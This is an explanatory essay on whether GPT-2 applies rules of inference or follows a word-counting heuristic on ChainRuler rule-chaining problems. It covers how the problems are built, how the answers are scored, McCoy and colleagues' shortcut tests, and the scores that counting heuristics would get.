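# Whether GPT-2 reasons deductively or counts words in rule-chaining problems

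## The rules of inference, the model, and what would count as using a rule

Deductive reasoning means drawing conclusions that cannot be false if the premises are true. From the premises "Jill is green," "If a person is green, that person is loud," and "If a person is loud, that person is guilty," it follows that Jill is guilty. The conclusion comes from the form of the sentences. Knowledge of the world doesn't help, since green people are not generally loud. A rule-chaining problem, like this one, gives a fact and several if-then rules and asks what follows from applying some of them one after another.

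Researchers use such problems to test whether language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text, can reason deductively. One of the models they tested is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Betz, Richardson and Voigt (2021) concluded in *Thinking Aloud* that GPT-2 applies no rules of inference to these problems, and that its answers depend on how often a word appears in the then-parts of the rules. To judge that conclusion, one needs to know what the rules of inference are and how to get an answer out of GPT-2. One also needs some idea of what would count as using a rule, which people disagree about.

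### The rules

In "if someone is green, then they are loud", the if-part is the antecedent and the then-part is the consequent. Rule-chaining problems call on four patterns:

- Modus ponens takes "if F then G" together with F, and gives G. If Jill is green, then she is loud; Jill is green; so Jill is loud.
- Modus tollens takes "if F then G" together with not-G, and gives not-F. If Omar is rich, then he is happy; Omar is not happy; so Omar is not rich.
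- Contraposition replaces "if F then G" by the equivalent "if not G then not F". "If Ana is careful, then she is calm" becomes "if Ana is not calm, then she is not careful".
- The chain rule, which logicians also call hypothetical syllogism, joins "if F then G" and "if G then H" into "if F then H". If Ben is big, then he is rough; if Ben is rough, then he is strong; so if Ben is big, then he is strong.

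The puzzles use the word "someone", so a solver also has to take the easy step of replacing "someone" with "Jill" before applying modus ponens.

The puzzle about Jill can be solved in at least two ways. A solver can use modus ponens twice, deriving "Jill is loud" as an intermediate step. Or the solver can first use the chain rule to derive "if someone is green, then they are guilty", and then use modus ponens once, without ever deriving "Jill is loud". Both routes are valid and lead to the same answer, so the answer does not show which one the solver used.

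The rules also have a direction. From "if someone is green, then they are loud" and "Jill is loud", nothing follows about whether Jill is green. A solver who had only noticed that "green" and "loud" go together would wrongly conclude that she is. Direction matters most when a chain contains a contraposed rule, as in this example from Betz and colleagues: Lily is blue; blue people are careful; careful people are loud; and if someone is not generous, then they are not loud. Two uses of modus ponens give "Lily is loud". The last rule can't be applied forwards, because "Lily is not generous" is not among the premises. The solver has to apply it backwards, by modus tollens. Since Lily is loud, it is false that she is not generous, so she is generous. The word "generous" appears only once in the chain, after a "not" in the antecedent of that rule.

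### GPT-2 and how to get an answer from it

GPT-2 is a transformer, a kind of neural network in which the processing of each word draws on the words before it. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word of a text from all the previous ones. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the training text came to 40GB from 8 million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found the pages by following links on the site Reddit that users there had rated well enough. In symbols, the model gives a text *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ the probability

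p(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = p(*s*₁) · p(*s*₂ | *s*₁) · … · p(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁),

where each *s* is a token, that is, a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list of 50,257. Training adjusts the model so that real text gets a high probability.

This objective doesn't mention logic, but a model trained on it might still learn some, because web pages contain arguments and a model that could draw an argument's conclusion would predict its last sentence better. Radford and colleagues similarly speculated that a large enough model would learn to carry out tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing so helps prediction. Whether GPT-2 learned modus ponens this way is an empirical question.

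OpenAI built the model in four sizes. The size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network:

| Layers | Width of each layer | Parameters, Radford and colleagues | Parameters, OpenAI's later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 768 | 117M | 124M |
| 24 | 1024 | 345M | 355M |
| 36 | 1280 | 762M | 774M |
| 48 | 1600 | 1,542M | 1,558M |

The later figures come from OpenAI's follow-up post of August 2019. In the notes to its published code, OpenAI attributed the difference to an error in the original counts, so "GPT-2 117M" and "GPT-2 124M" are the same model. Radford and colleagues used the name GPT-2 only for the largest of the four models, whose parameter count is usually rounded to 1.5B, but later writers use it for all four.

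A model that predicts words does not tick boxes, so a multiple-choice test needs a way of reading off its choice. The usual way is to compute how probable the model makes each option as a continuation of the problem, and to take the most probable option as the answer. Radford and colleagues did this with the Children's Book Test, in which the task is to choose a missing word from ten candidates. They tested the model zero-shot, meaning as released, with no training on the task. Betz and colleagues scored their rule-chaining problems the same way. If *c* is the text of the problem and *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ are the options, then

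answer = the *a*ᵢ for which p(*a*ᵢ | *c*) is largest.

For the puzzle about Jill the options are "Jill is guilty", "Jill is not guilty" and "Jill is innocent". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given what comes before:

p("Jill is guilty" | *c*) = p("Jill" | *c*) · p("is" | *c*, "Jill") · p("guilty" | *c*, "Jill is").

All three options start with "Jill is", so the first two factors are the same for each, and the comparison depends only on how probable GPT-2 makes "guilty", "not guilty" and "innocent" as the next words. A chain of inferences inside the model could raise the probability of "guilty", but so could the word's appearance a sentence or two earlier, since texts tend to repeat words. We can't tell from the score which of these happened.

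The method also always selects one of the three options, even if GPT-2 would have continued with something else, and random guessing is right one time in three. For finer measurements, Betz and colleagues dropped the third option and divided the probability of the right answer by the sum of its probability and that of its negation. If "Jill is guilty" got 0.03 and "Jill is not guilty" got 0.01, the score would be 0.75. Because the score only compares the two probabilities, it can be high even when both are low.

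### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose that in a batch of puzzles, the predicate of the right answer is always the one that occurs most often in the rules. A program that applies modus ponens and one that counts words would both get every puzzle right. Adding more puzzles with the same coincidence would not show which method a program uses. A pattern like this, which lets a program predict the right answers in some data without applying the rules, is a shortcut.

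To test whether a model relies on a suspected heuristic, researchers can write the heuristic down precisely, then set problems on which it gives the wrong answer alongside problems on which it gives the right one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) has become the standard example of such a test, and Betz and colleagues compare GPT-2's heuristic to the ones it found. The paper studied natural language inference, the task of telling whether one sentence implies another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This heuristic often gives the right answer, as with "The banker near the judge saw the actor", which does imply "The banker saw the actor". But it gives the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which share the same words although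 the first doesn't imply the second. They had reason to suspect models of using it, because in MNLI, a standard training set for the task, they counted 2,158 examples that support the heuristic and only 261 that contradict it.

They added two narrower heuristics. Under one, the answer is "yes" whenever the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of words from the first, and under the other, whenever it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five sentence patterns on which it is right and five on which it is wrong, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each pattern.

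Four models that had done well on the ordinary test then took this one. Among them was BERT, a transformer that scored about 84% on the ordinary test and was one of the best systems for the task at the time. Where the heuristics give the right answer, all four models were almost always right. Where the heuristics give the wrong answer, most scores were under 10%, although random guessing would have scored 50%. A score that far below chance means the model was consistently following a wrong policy, not just confused. Averaging the two halves would have hidden this, since a model that always says "yes" also scores 50% overall.

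One of the patterns concerns if-then sentences. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not imply that the lawyer danced. BERT's accuracy on such pairs was 0%, so it treated the consequent of a conditional as established every time, whether or not anyone had said that the doctor resigned.

McCoy and colleagues tested people to see whether the sentences were simply hard. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves, 75% and 77%, so the heuristics did not cause their mistakes.

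They also retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples of the same patterns, and the scores rose steeply. This suggests that the earlier errors were due more to the ordinary training data than to the design of the networks. But a model could also score well after retraining by using a new shortcut. In one run, they left out passive sentences whose conclusion follows but kept many whose conclusion does not. BERT then scored 0% on the missing pattern, probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another and now treated the passive as a sign that the conclusion does not follow.

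A test of this design cannot distinguish between heuristics that give the same answers on the same items. McCoy and colleagues respected this limit by writing that the models behaved in a way *consistent with* the heuristics. They controlled for the overlap they knew about by choosing examples for each broad heuristic that did not also fit the narrower ones, but this method cannot control for heuristics that nobody has thought of.

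### Rule puzzles in plain English

Some older tests required neural networks to apply a single rule given in an ordinary sentence, for instance that sheep are afraid of wolves. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) used sets of rules that a model has to chain together. Their problems inspired those of Betz and colleagues. To their knowledge, nobody had studied transformers systematically on such problems before. Earlier work in artificial intelligence had mostly translated knowledge into a formal language for a theorem prover, but Clark and colleagues left it in English. A typical problem of theirs has facts such as "Bob is big" and "Alan is young", rules such as "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and a statement to mark true or false. "Bob is green" is true, because Bob is big, therefore rough, therefore green. A statement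 counts as false if it cannot be proved from the text. The names, facts and rules change from problem to problem, so remembering earlier answers doesn't help.

Clark and colleagues called their models RuleTakers and, unlike GPT-2 in the 2021 test, these had trained on tens of thousands of such problems. One of their examples shows why the format is useful. Given that metals conduct electricity, insulators do not, iron things are metal, and nails are iron, the model answers "true" to the statement that nails conduct electricity. If one rule is changed so that iron things are insulators, the answer changes to "false". Background knowledge about nails would have given the wrong answer in the second case.

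### Three standards

"GPT-2 reasons deductively" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The least demanding standard is an answer standard, which requires the model's answers to agree with what the rules imply. Clark and colleagues claimed that their models, which reached 99% on new problems, met this standard. They said that the models reliably emulate the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, but left open whether the models are "actually 'reasoning'". The standard is weak because a model that only counts words can also meet it if the problems are ones where word counts predict the answers.

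Under a robustness standard, the agreement must survive a change in the statistics of the problems. The answer should stay the same when the wording changes but the logic does not, as when Jill is renamed or irrelevant rules are added, and it should change when the logic changes, even if nearly all the wording stays. Clark and colleagues ran the second kind of check. They took statements that their model had correctly marked true and deleted one sentence on which the proof depended. The answer should then always have flipped to false, but it did so 81% of the time. Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the answer unchanged in over 99% of cases. So the model mostly tracked the proof, but in about a fifth of the cases where a necessary sentence was deleted, its answer depended on something else, which its ordinary score did not reveal.

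Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, puts robustness into symbols. Write κ(· | *x*) for the probabilities that a model gives to continuations of a text *x*. For any change *t* that preserves the logic of *x*, the distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) should be at most some small ε. And for a rule *r* such as modus ponens, whenever *y* follows from *x* by *r*, the model should satisfy

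κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ,

again with a small δ, and should go on doing so when the wording changes. The second condition is a good deal stricter than multiple choice. GPT-2 could rank the right option first while giving it a probability of one in a thousand, which would pass a three-option test and fail Højer's by a wide margin.

Another standard concerns process and requires that something happen inside the model that corresponds to the steps of an inference. For Jill, this might be an internal state that represents "Jill is loud", arises from the first rule, and affects the answer. Finding no such state would not settle whether the model meets the standard, because it might have taken another valid route, such as combining the two rules first.

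Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. A student who knows modus ponens but makes slips meets the process standard and fails the strictest forms of the other two. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any finite test of robustness without doing any inference. A bad score also does not prove that a model lacks what it needs for a task, since it may have it and not use it. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT got 0% on sentence pairs that differ only in who did what to whom, although other tests had shown that it carries information about subjects and objects. Still, if a model's answers rise and fall with word counts over a wide range of problems, inference does not decide those answers, whatever else the model contains.

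### Whether to call it reasoning

By 2025 companies were selling some language models as "reasoning models" because these write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the word "reasoning" had become disputed. Højer proposes replacing it with "inference". The definitions Højer collects amount to thinking about something logically and systematically, but Højer argues that researchers apply the label to any text that looks like step-by-step thought, whatever produced it. A language model is a Markov kernel, a fixed mapping from the text so far to probabilities for the next token. Training fits this mapping to the statistics of the data and never requires it to respect logic. For Højer, even good results on the two measures above would show only that a model's mapping is stable.

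The argument seems to prove less than intended. Any machine that turns a text of limited length into probabilities is a Markov kernel, including a program that parses the puzzle, applies modus ponens until it derives nothing new, and gives the conclusion a probability of 1. The argument therefore depends on the point about training, but the model could have learned some logic even though training does not require it. The proposed word, "inference", is also awkward. In machine learning it means roughly prediction, which GPT-2 does all the time, but in logic it means deriving a conclusion by a rule, which Betz and colleagues deny that GPT-2 does.

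György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, care less about the word than about the score. Deduction, they argue, leaves no room for error, so a good average is the wrong target. Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss over some distribution of problems. They want a low loss on the worst problem that one could pose:

exact loss = the largest loss over all well-formed problems *x*.

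A model that errs on one puzzle in a million has an average loss close to zero but the worst possible exact loss. Exact loss takes the robustness standard to its limit. György and colleagues offer it as a goal for building machines, one that formal systems already reach, and they say they are avoiding the philosophical question. As a test of who reasons, it would exclude people too, including the linguists who scored 97%. It is also too strict to be much use as a test of GPT-2, because a model could fall far short of it and still apply modus ponens much of the time.

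In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information, and hold that it can be purely behavioural. They consider it too narrow to reserve reasoning for beings with causal expectations about the world, as some writers do. They add that people learn much of their reasoning by imitating others, often without grasping the principles behind it. They conclude that a model is reasoning if it imitates the steps of thinking a problem through and makes progress by doing so, though they grant that this reasoning is brittle and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

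Kempt and Lavie extend this generosity only to models with further training in writing out and checking steps. For models with only the original training on text, they accept the older description "stochastic parrot", which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a system that strings words together by likelihood without understanding them. GPT-2 as released is one of these models, so even on the most permissive of these views, the case for it has to come from what it does with the problems.

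## The ChainRuler test and what GPT-2 did on it

Betz and colleagues called their collection of rule-chaining problems ChainRuler. They mainly wanted to know whether GPT-2 does better when it first writes something about a problem, so they needed its direct answers for comparison. The direct answers followed such a regular pattern that they became a separate finding. The claim that GPT-2 counts words instead of reasoning is based on this pattern.

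### How to build a ChainRuler problem

Each problem is an English version of a logical form. In what follows, F ⊃ G is short for "if someone is F, then they are G". The recipe goes like this:

1. Choose a conclusion, which will be the correct answer: "*a* is G", where *a* is a person and G is a predicate such as "guilty". Some conclusions are negated instead ("*a* is not G").
2. Add two false alternatives. One is the plain negation, "*a* is not G". The other is "*a* is Ḡ", where Ḡ is a predicate whose meaning excludes G, as "innocent" excludes "guilty".
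3. Choose a fact about the same person, "*a* is F" or "*a* is not F".
4. Write a chain of *l* rules that leads from the fact to the conclusion: F ⊃ I₁, I₁ ⊃ I₂, …, I₍*l*₋₁₎ ⊃ G. The I's are intermediate predicates.
5. In the problems with contraposition, turn the last rule round, so that I₍*l*₋₁₎ ⊃ G becomes not-G ⊃ not-I₍*l*₋₁₎.
6. Add *k* distractors, H₁ ⊃ X₁, …, H*ₖ* ⊃ X*ₖ*. Draw each consequent X at random from four possibilities: G, not-G, Ḡ and not-Ḡ.
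7. Shuffle the fact, the chain and the distractors into a random order.

Names, pairs of opposed predicates and simple sentence patterns from a database then replace the letters. In Jill's problem, F is "green", I₁ is "loud", G is "guilty" and Ḡ is "innocent".

The depth of a problem is the length *l* of its chain, and its breadth is the number *k* of distractors. Jill's problem has depth 2 and breadth 1, and Lily's has depth 3 and breadth 2. Some distractors may happen to end in the right predicate, so breadth alone doesn't measure how misleading they are. Betz and colleagues therefore also counted the distractors whose consequent differs from the predicate of the correct answer, and called this number the effective distraction.

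One sample problem shows the difference between breadth and effective distraction. Chris is gray; if someone is gray, they are clever; if someone is clever, they are tall. There are two distractors: if someone is boring, they are tall, and if someone is tired, they are small. The right answer is "Chris is tall". The breadth is 2, but the effective distraction is 1 because the rule about boring people also ends in "tall" and only the rule about tired people counts.

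Effective distraction is a little crude as a measure, because two problems with the same value can differ in how strongly their wording favours a wrong answer. For example, a distractor ending in "not small" would also add 1, although "Chris is not small" is not among the options and nearly means that Chris is tall.

The distractors never change the correct answer. In Jill's problem the distractor is "If someone is empty, then they are innocent." Nothing in the problem implies that Jill is empty, so modus ponens can't use this rule. A solver could validly apply it backwards to infer that Jill is not empty, because she is guilty and therefore not innocent, but this doesn't help answer the question. The distractor does change which words the problem contains and how often they appear.

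ChainRuler draws the consequents at random, independently of the chain, so the word counts vary while the logic stays the same. In some problems the counts favour the right answer and in others a wrong one. ChainRuler produces both kinds of problem by chance, whereas McCoy and colleagues had to write separate sentence patterns for cases where their suspected heuristics succeed and cases where they fail.

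Other tests with distractors don't necessarily have this property. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen much newer models chains of up to 128 rules, and most models got nearly all of them right. Another part of the test added up to 128 distractors, but these concern unrelated terms and are not supposed to mention the term in the question, so they would not mislead a program that counts consequents. In ChainRuler, every distractor ends in the right predicate, its opposite, or the negation of one of them.

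Betz and colleagues gave the problems zero-shot to the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and took the most probable of the three options as its answer. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

### Two problems, solved by inference and by counting

In the Jill problem, two uses of modus ponens give the right answer, "Jill is guilty". A program that follows the consequent-counting heuristic would ignore the fact and the if-parts and look only at how the three rules end, which is with "loud", "guilty" and "innocent". Since "loud" is not an answer option, the program would find a tie between "guilty" and "innocent", with one occurrence each and none for "not guilty".

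Counting words therefore produces a tie for Jill. A language model's probabilities hardly ever tie exactly, so something else would decide between the two words, perhaps how common each is in ordinary text. A different draw for the single distractor would have broken the tie in the count without changing the reason Jill is guilty. If the distractor had ended in "guilty", the count would have been two to zero for the right answer. If it had ended in "not innocent", "guilty" would have been the only option that occurred.

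Lily's problem has five rules:

| Rule | Part in the proof | Consequent |
|---|---|---|
| If someone is blue, then they are careful. | Lily is blue, so she is careful. | careful |
| If someone is careful, then they are loud. | She is careful, so she is loud. | loud |
| If someone is not generous, then they are not loud. | She is loud, so she is generous. | not loud |
| If someone is in need of money, then they are not generous. | none | not generous |
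| If someone is guilty, then they are not generous. | none | not generous |

The options are "generous", "not generous" and "stingy". The correct inference is that Lily is generous. "Not generous" occurs twice and the other two options don't occur, so the counting heuristic picks the wrong answer.

The counting heuristic fails on this problem partly because contraposition has moved "generous" out of the then-part of the last rule in the chain, the one then-part where the right answer would otherwise be sure to appear. Both distractors also happen to end in the same wrong answer, so the heuristic would fail even without the contraposition. If the third rule were "If someone is loud, then they are generous", "generous" would appear in one then-part and the wrong answer in two.

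Negated conclusions work the same way in another sample problem. The premises are that Bill is brown; if someone is lonely, they are not brown; and if someone is big, they are not popular. The options are "lonely", "not lonely" and "not popular". Modus tollens on the first rule gives "Bill is not lonely" in one step. The second rule is a distractor, but a model that counts words would choose "not popular" because it is the only option that appears as a consequent.

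### What a program that only counts would score

Betz and colleagues did not calculate how well the heuristic would do on their problems, but this is easy to work out from the recipe above, which is where the figures in this part come from. Suppose the conclusion has no "not", there is no contraposition, all four consequents are equally likely in each distractor, and the program picks at random when options tie.

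The last rule of the chain always ends in the right predicate, so the right answer starts with one occurrence and the wrong answers with none. If there is one distractor, there are four equally likely cases. In Jill's problem they would be these:

| The distractor ends in | "guilty" | "not guilty" | "innocent" | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guilty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not guilty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
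| innocent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| not innocent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The expected score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 3/4.

With two distractors there are sixteen equally likely pairs of consequents. In seven of them at least one distractor ends in "guilty", and the program is certain to be right. In one pair both end in "not innocent", and it is right again. Four pairs combine "not innocent" with one of the wrong options and produce a two-way tie. Two pairs combine "not guilty" with "innocent" and produce a three-way tie. In the last two pairs, both distractors end in the same wrong option, which wins. The expected score is therefore

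(7 · 1 + 1 · 1 + 4 · 1/2 + 2 · 1/3 + 2 · 0)/16 = 2/3.

After contraposition, the last rule of the chain ends in the negation of an intermediate predicate, so the chain adds nothing to the count of any option. Only the distractors affect the counts, and they are equally likely to end in each of the three options. The program therefore picks each option equally often and is right exactly one time in three, however many distractors there are.

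The same method gives the scores for larger numbers of distractors, and for the unlucky problems in which no distractor ends in the right predicate, so that the effective distraction equals the breadth:

| Distractors | No contraposition, all draws | No contraposition, unlucky draws | Contraposition, all draws | Contraposition, unlucky draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 33% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 33% | 11% |
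| 2 | 67% | 41% | 33% | 4% |
| 3 | 63% | 22% | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 59% | 11% | 33% | under 1% |

A solver that applied the rules correctly would score 100% everywhere in this table. A program that ignores what the rules mean still gets well over half of the ordinary problems right, even with four distractors, so a good average on problems without contraposition is no evidence of inference. In reviewing earlier work, Betz and colleagues describe GPT-2 as having a "strong zero-shot performance" on the task. This is consistent with their denial that it reasons, since counting can also produce a strong average. The change in score from one column to the next is what distinguishes counting from reasoning.

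### How GPT-2 answered

Betz and colleagues sorted the problems by depth, by effective distraction and by whether they involved contraposition, and measured GPT-2's accuracy in each group. When the distractors favoured the right answer, accuracy was very high. It was still substantial at an effective distraction of 2 if there was no contraposition. When many distractors ended in something other than the right predicate, GPT-2 did much worse than random guessing. An effective distraction above 3 was enough to bring accuracy below one third.

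The counting program would behave similarly. Without contraposition, and with no distractors favoring the right answer, its score falls below one third at the third distractor. Distractors that favor the right answer would delay that drop, so the table and GPT-2's results shouldn't match exactly. But GPT-2's fall below chance, like BERT's, suggests that it consistently follows a wrong policy. Weak or confused inference would leave accuracy at one third or above.

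GPT-2 was particularly inaccurate on problems involving contraposition, as the heuristic would suggest. Betz and colleagues point out that the heuristic fails on these problems even without distractors, because no consequent contains the right answer. A model that strictly counted consequents would still average one third on them, the same as guessing, because its lucky draws would offset the unlucky ones. But Betz and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does much worse than guessing when effective distraction is high or a problem involves contraposition. If that is true of contraposed problems as a whole, strict counting of consequents can't fully explain GPT-2's results.

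In logical terms, these errors treat the then-part of a rule as established when nobody has said that the if-part is true. An example is answering that Lily is not generous because of the rule "If someone is guilty, then they are not generous". BERT always made this mistake in the test by McCoy and colleagues, but it was less prone to the corresponding mistake about the if-part. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly did not conclude that the doctor resigned in 49% of cases. BERT was trained on a different task, so the comparison is loose, but in both models the then-part of a conditional seems to have influenced the answer in a way that logic doesn't justify.

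For a finer measurement, Betz and colleagues used the score that compares only the right answer and its negation. They plotted it against "total epistemic luck" (total luck), the number of times the right predicate occurs in the text without a "not" before it. When total luck was 0, GPT-2 gave the right answer an average score of .25. The score rose in nearly a straight line and was above .8 at a total luck of 6.

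The score compares only two answers, so GPT-2 would score .5, not one third, if it gave them equal probability. A score of .25 means that the wrong answer, the negation, is three times as probable as the right one, while .8 means that the right answer is four times as probable as its negation. Even with a score of .8, GPT-2 could still get the three-way question wrong, because "innocent" might be more probable than either.

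If the score rises in a straight line between those two values, each further occurrence adds about .09, and the right answer starts to score higher than its negation between the second and third occurrences. A solver that used the rules would score close to 1 whether the predicate occurred once or six times, since the right answer follows from the chain in either case. If GPT-2 combined some inference with a bias toward repeated words, its score might still rise with each occurrence, but one would expect it to start above .5.

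For a problem with an un-negated conclusion, total luck is closely related to the other measures. The right predicate can occur without "not" only at the end of the chain and at the end of a distractor. That gives

total luck = 1 + breadth − effective distraction

without contraposition, and one less than that with it. The total luck is 1 for Jill, 2 for Chris and 0 for Lily.

So among such problems, a total luck of 0 occurs only with contraposition. The curve pools problems with and without contraposition, so part of the difference between its left end and the rest may come from contraposition rather than the number of occurrences. Contraposition can't explain the whole climb, because both kinds of problem can have any total luck from 1 upwards. The right end of the curve probably rests on far fewer problems than the middle. A problem without contraposition reaches a total luck of 6 only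 if five of its distractors end in the right predicate, which happens about once in a thousand draws if it has exactly five distractors.

The gradual rise also suggests that "counting" only loosely describes what GPT-2 does. A program that tallied consequents and chose the most frequent one would switch answers as soon as the lead changed. Averaging over many problems would smooth out some of that abruptness, but the curve is at least as compatible with the simpler explanation that each further occurrence of a word makes GPT-2 somewhat more likely to produce it again.

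### Replacing the if-parts

These results show that GPT-2's answers correlate with word counts. GPT-2 may also do a little inference, but with much less effect on its answers than the counts have. To test this, Betz and colleagues ran another experiment, replacing the antecedents of all the rules with unrelated or nonsensical statements and leaving the consequents unchanged.

They print no example, but Jill's problem might become: "Jill is green. If the river is frozen, then they are innocent. If the shops are closed, then they are loud. If the train is late, then they are guilty." The fact no longer connects with any rule, and the rules no longer connect with one another, so nothing follows about whether Jill is guilty. But the consequents are the same as before, so the count is still one for "guilty", one for "innocent" and none for "not guilty".

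Replacing the antecedents separates the two explanations more directly than anything else in the study. A solver that relies on the rules cannot infer the original answers from the altered problems, so its accuracy should collapse when scored against those answers. The accuracy of a solver that counts words should stay the same. If the probability GPT-2 gives to an answer depends partly on how often the answer occurs and partly on whether it follows from the rules, the change removes only the second influence, and accuracy should drop by roughly as much as inference had contributed.

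Betz and colleagues found that the replacement did not affect GPT-2's performance. By that reasoning, inference contributed almost nothing to its accuracy. The earlier results could show only that counts matter a great deal, but this one indicates that GPT-2 did equally well without the connection between a rule's if-part and the rest of the problem, even though no rule of inference can apply without that connection.

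The change also has an advantage over deleting sentences. When Clark and colleagues removed a sentence that the proof needed, their trained models usually flipped their answer, and 98% of the sentences whose removal caused a flip belonged to the proof. This is good evidence that those models were sensitive to the right sentences. But deleting a sentence also deletes its words, and the missing words could in principle have caused some of the flips. The GPT-2 experiment leaves the consequents in place, so a model that only counts consequents gets the same input before and after the change.

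Some newer models do react when a rule's condition changes. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) replaced conditions in problems that such models were solving by writing out their steps, and this changed which step the models were likely to take next.

Betz and colleagues describe the GPT-2 experiment in a single sentence, though much of the argument depends on it. They give no accuracy figures and don't say how large a difference they could have detected. Accuracy could also have stayed the same while individual answers changed, if GPT-2 got some problems newly wrong and as many others newly right. A table of its answers to each problem before and after the replacement would have shown whether this happened.

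### The conclusion Betz and colleagues drew

Betz and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 follows the consequent-counting heuristic and does not apply the rules of inference one after another. In their words, it "does not, per se, engage in deductive reasoning".

They are cautious when they first present the results. They say the accuracy figures "suggest" this, and they use the experiment with the replaced antecedents to corroborate what they call a conjecture. In the closing section, they state the heuristic as a fact about GPT-2, without qualification.

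GPT-2's direct answers very clearly fail a robustness standard, because a random change in irrelevant rules can take accuracy from very high to below chance while the logic stays the same. The evidence is weaker for the claim that no inference takes place inside the model, since it comes only from answers and probabilities. The results with replaced antecedents make it likely that inference had no noticeable effect on the answers, but they can't show whether GPT-2 represented "Jill is loud" at some point without using it.

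The words "per se" also limit the conclusion to GPT-2 answering immediately, given only the problem. Betz and colleagues thought that the text GPT-2 writes before answering could contain some reasoning, even though the final choice does not.

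## What the ChainRuler test can and cannot separate

The ChainRuler results show that GPT-2's answers depend heavily on word counts, but they don't show which words matter. Betz and colleagues describe the heuristic as counting consequents when they report accuracy, but they explain why added text helps in terms of total luck, which also includes occurrences in the if-parts. They treat these as one heuristic, although the two descriptions make different predictions for problems with contraposition.

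### Consequents or mentions

Total luck counts mentions of only the right answer's predicate, so it can't be used to choose between options. The mention-counting heuristic turns it into a procedure for choosing by counting mentions of every option's wording, so that "not generous" counts towards "Lily is not generous" but not towards "Lily is generous".

On problems without contraposition, a heuristic that counts predicates in both the if-parts and then-parts of rules gives the same answers as the consequent-counting heuristic, because the three options' predicates appear only in the then-parts.

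With contraposition, the then-part (consequent) of the chain's last rule mentions none of the options, but its if-part mentions a wrong one. In Lily's problem the rule begins "If someone is not generous", and the wrong option also contains the words "is not generous". If we delete the two distractors from her problem, a program that counts consequents has to guess, because none of them match an option. A program that counts mentions finds one for "not generous" and always gets the problem wrong.

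The same thing happens when the right answer contains a "not". The rule that proves "Bill is not lonely" begins "If someone is lonely", because contraposition always concludes the opposite of a rule's if-part.

Under the same assumptions as before, a program that counts mentions can be right on a contraposed problem with one distractor only if the distractor ends in "generous", which happens one time in four. Even then, "generous" only ties with "not generous", so the expected score is 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8.

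| Distractors | Counting consequents | Counting mentions | Applying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 13% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 19% | 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% | 100% |

GPT-2's below-chance accuracy on contraposed problems is evidence that it counts mentions, if that accuracy holds on average over all of them. But the low scores could also come mainly from problems with unlucky distractors, on which a program that counts consequents does badly too. Contraposed problems without distractors would be the most informative. Sorting by effective distraction doesn't isolate them, because problems in which every distractor ends in the right predicate also have a value of 0.

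The experiment with replaced if-parts suggests the opposite. Replacing the if-parts of a contraposed problem also removes the misleading "not generous". The score of a program that counts mentions should therefore rise from the values in the table to about one third, while the score of a program that counts consequents should stay the same. Performance did not change, but Betz and colleagues give no separate results for contraposed problems, so an overall average could have hidden an improvement on them.

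A simpler mechanism might explain both observations. Each "not" in the problem may make GPT-2 more likely to write "not" after "Lily is", and so to answer "Lily is not generous". Contraposition adds two to the last rule, and replacing the if-parts removes only one of them, so some of the bias towards the negated answer would remain. This would lower accuracy only where the right answer has no "not", so scores for negated and un-negated conclusions should differ.

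The definition of total luck is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it gives Bill's problem a total luck of 1 because "lonely" occurs there without a "not", even though that occurrence favours a wrong answer. If the published curve includes such problems, GPT-2 responds to repeated wording more strongly than the curve shows.

### Recent words

GPT-2 might also tend to choose whichever option was mentioned last. ChainRuler shuffles the sentences, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because in a random order an option that appears more often is also more likely to appear last. A program that always chooses the last-mentioned option would therefore often give the same answer as one that counts.

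On problems without contraposition, this program would score 75% with one distractor, exactly like a program that counts consequents, and 63% with two, against 67% for counting. The two differ more when no distractor ends in the right predicate:

| Distractors, none ending in the right predicate | Choosing the most frequent option | Choosing the last option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 41% | 48% |
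| 3 | 22% | 37% |
| 4 | 11% | 30% |

Both programs score below one third by the fourth distractor, as GPT-2 did when effective distraction exceeded 3. Replacing the if-parts would not affect either program, because the then-parts keep their order. GPT-2's scores at high distraction were substantially below chance, which fits counting better than pure recency, but a mixture of the two would also fit. One could check this with the existing problems by taking those in which the options have equal counts and testing whether GPT-2 chooses the last option more often.

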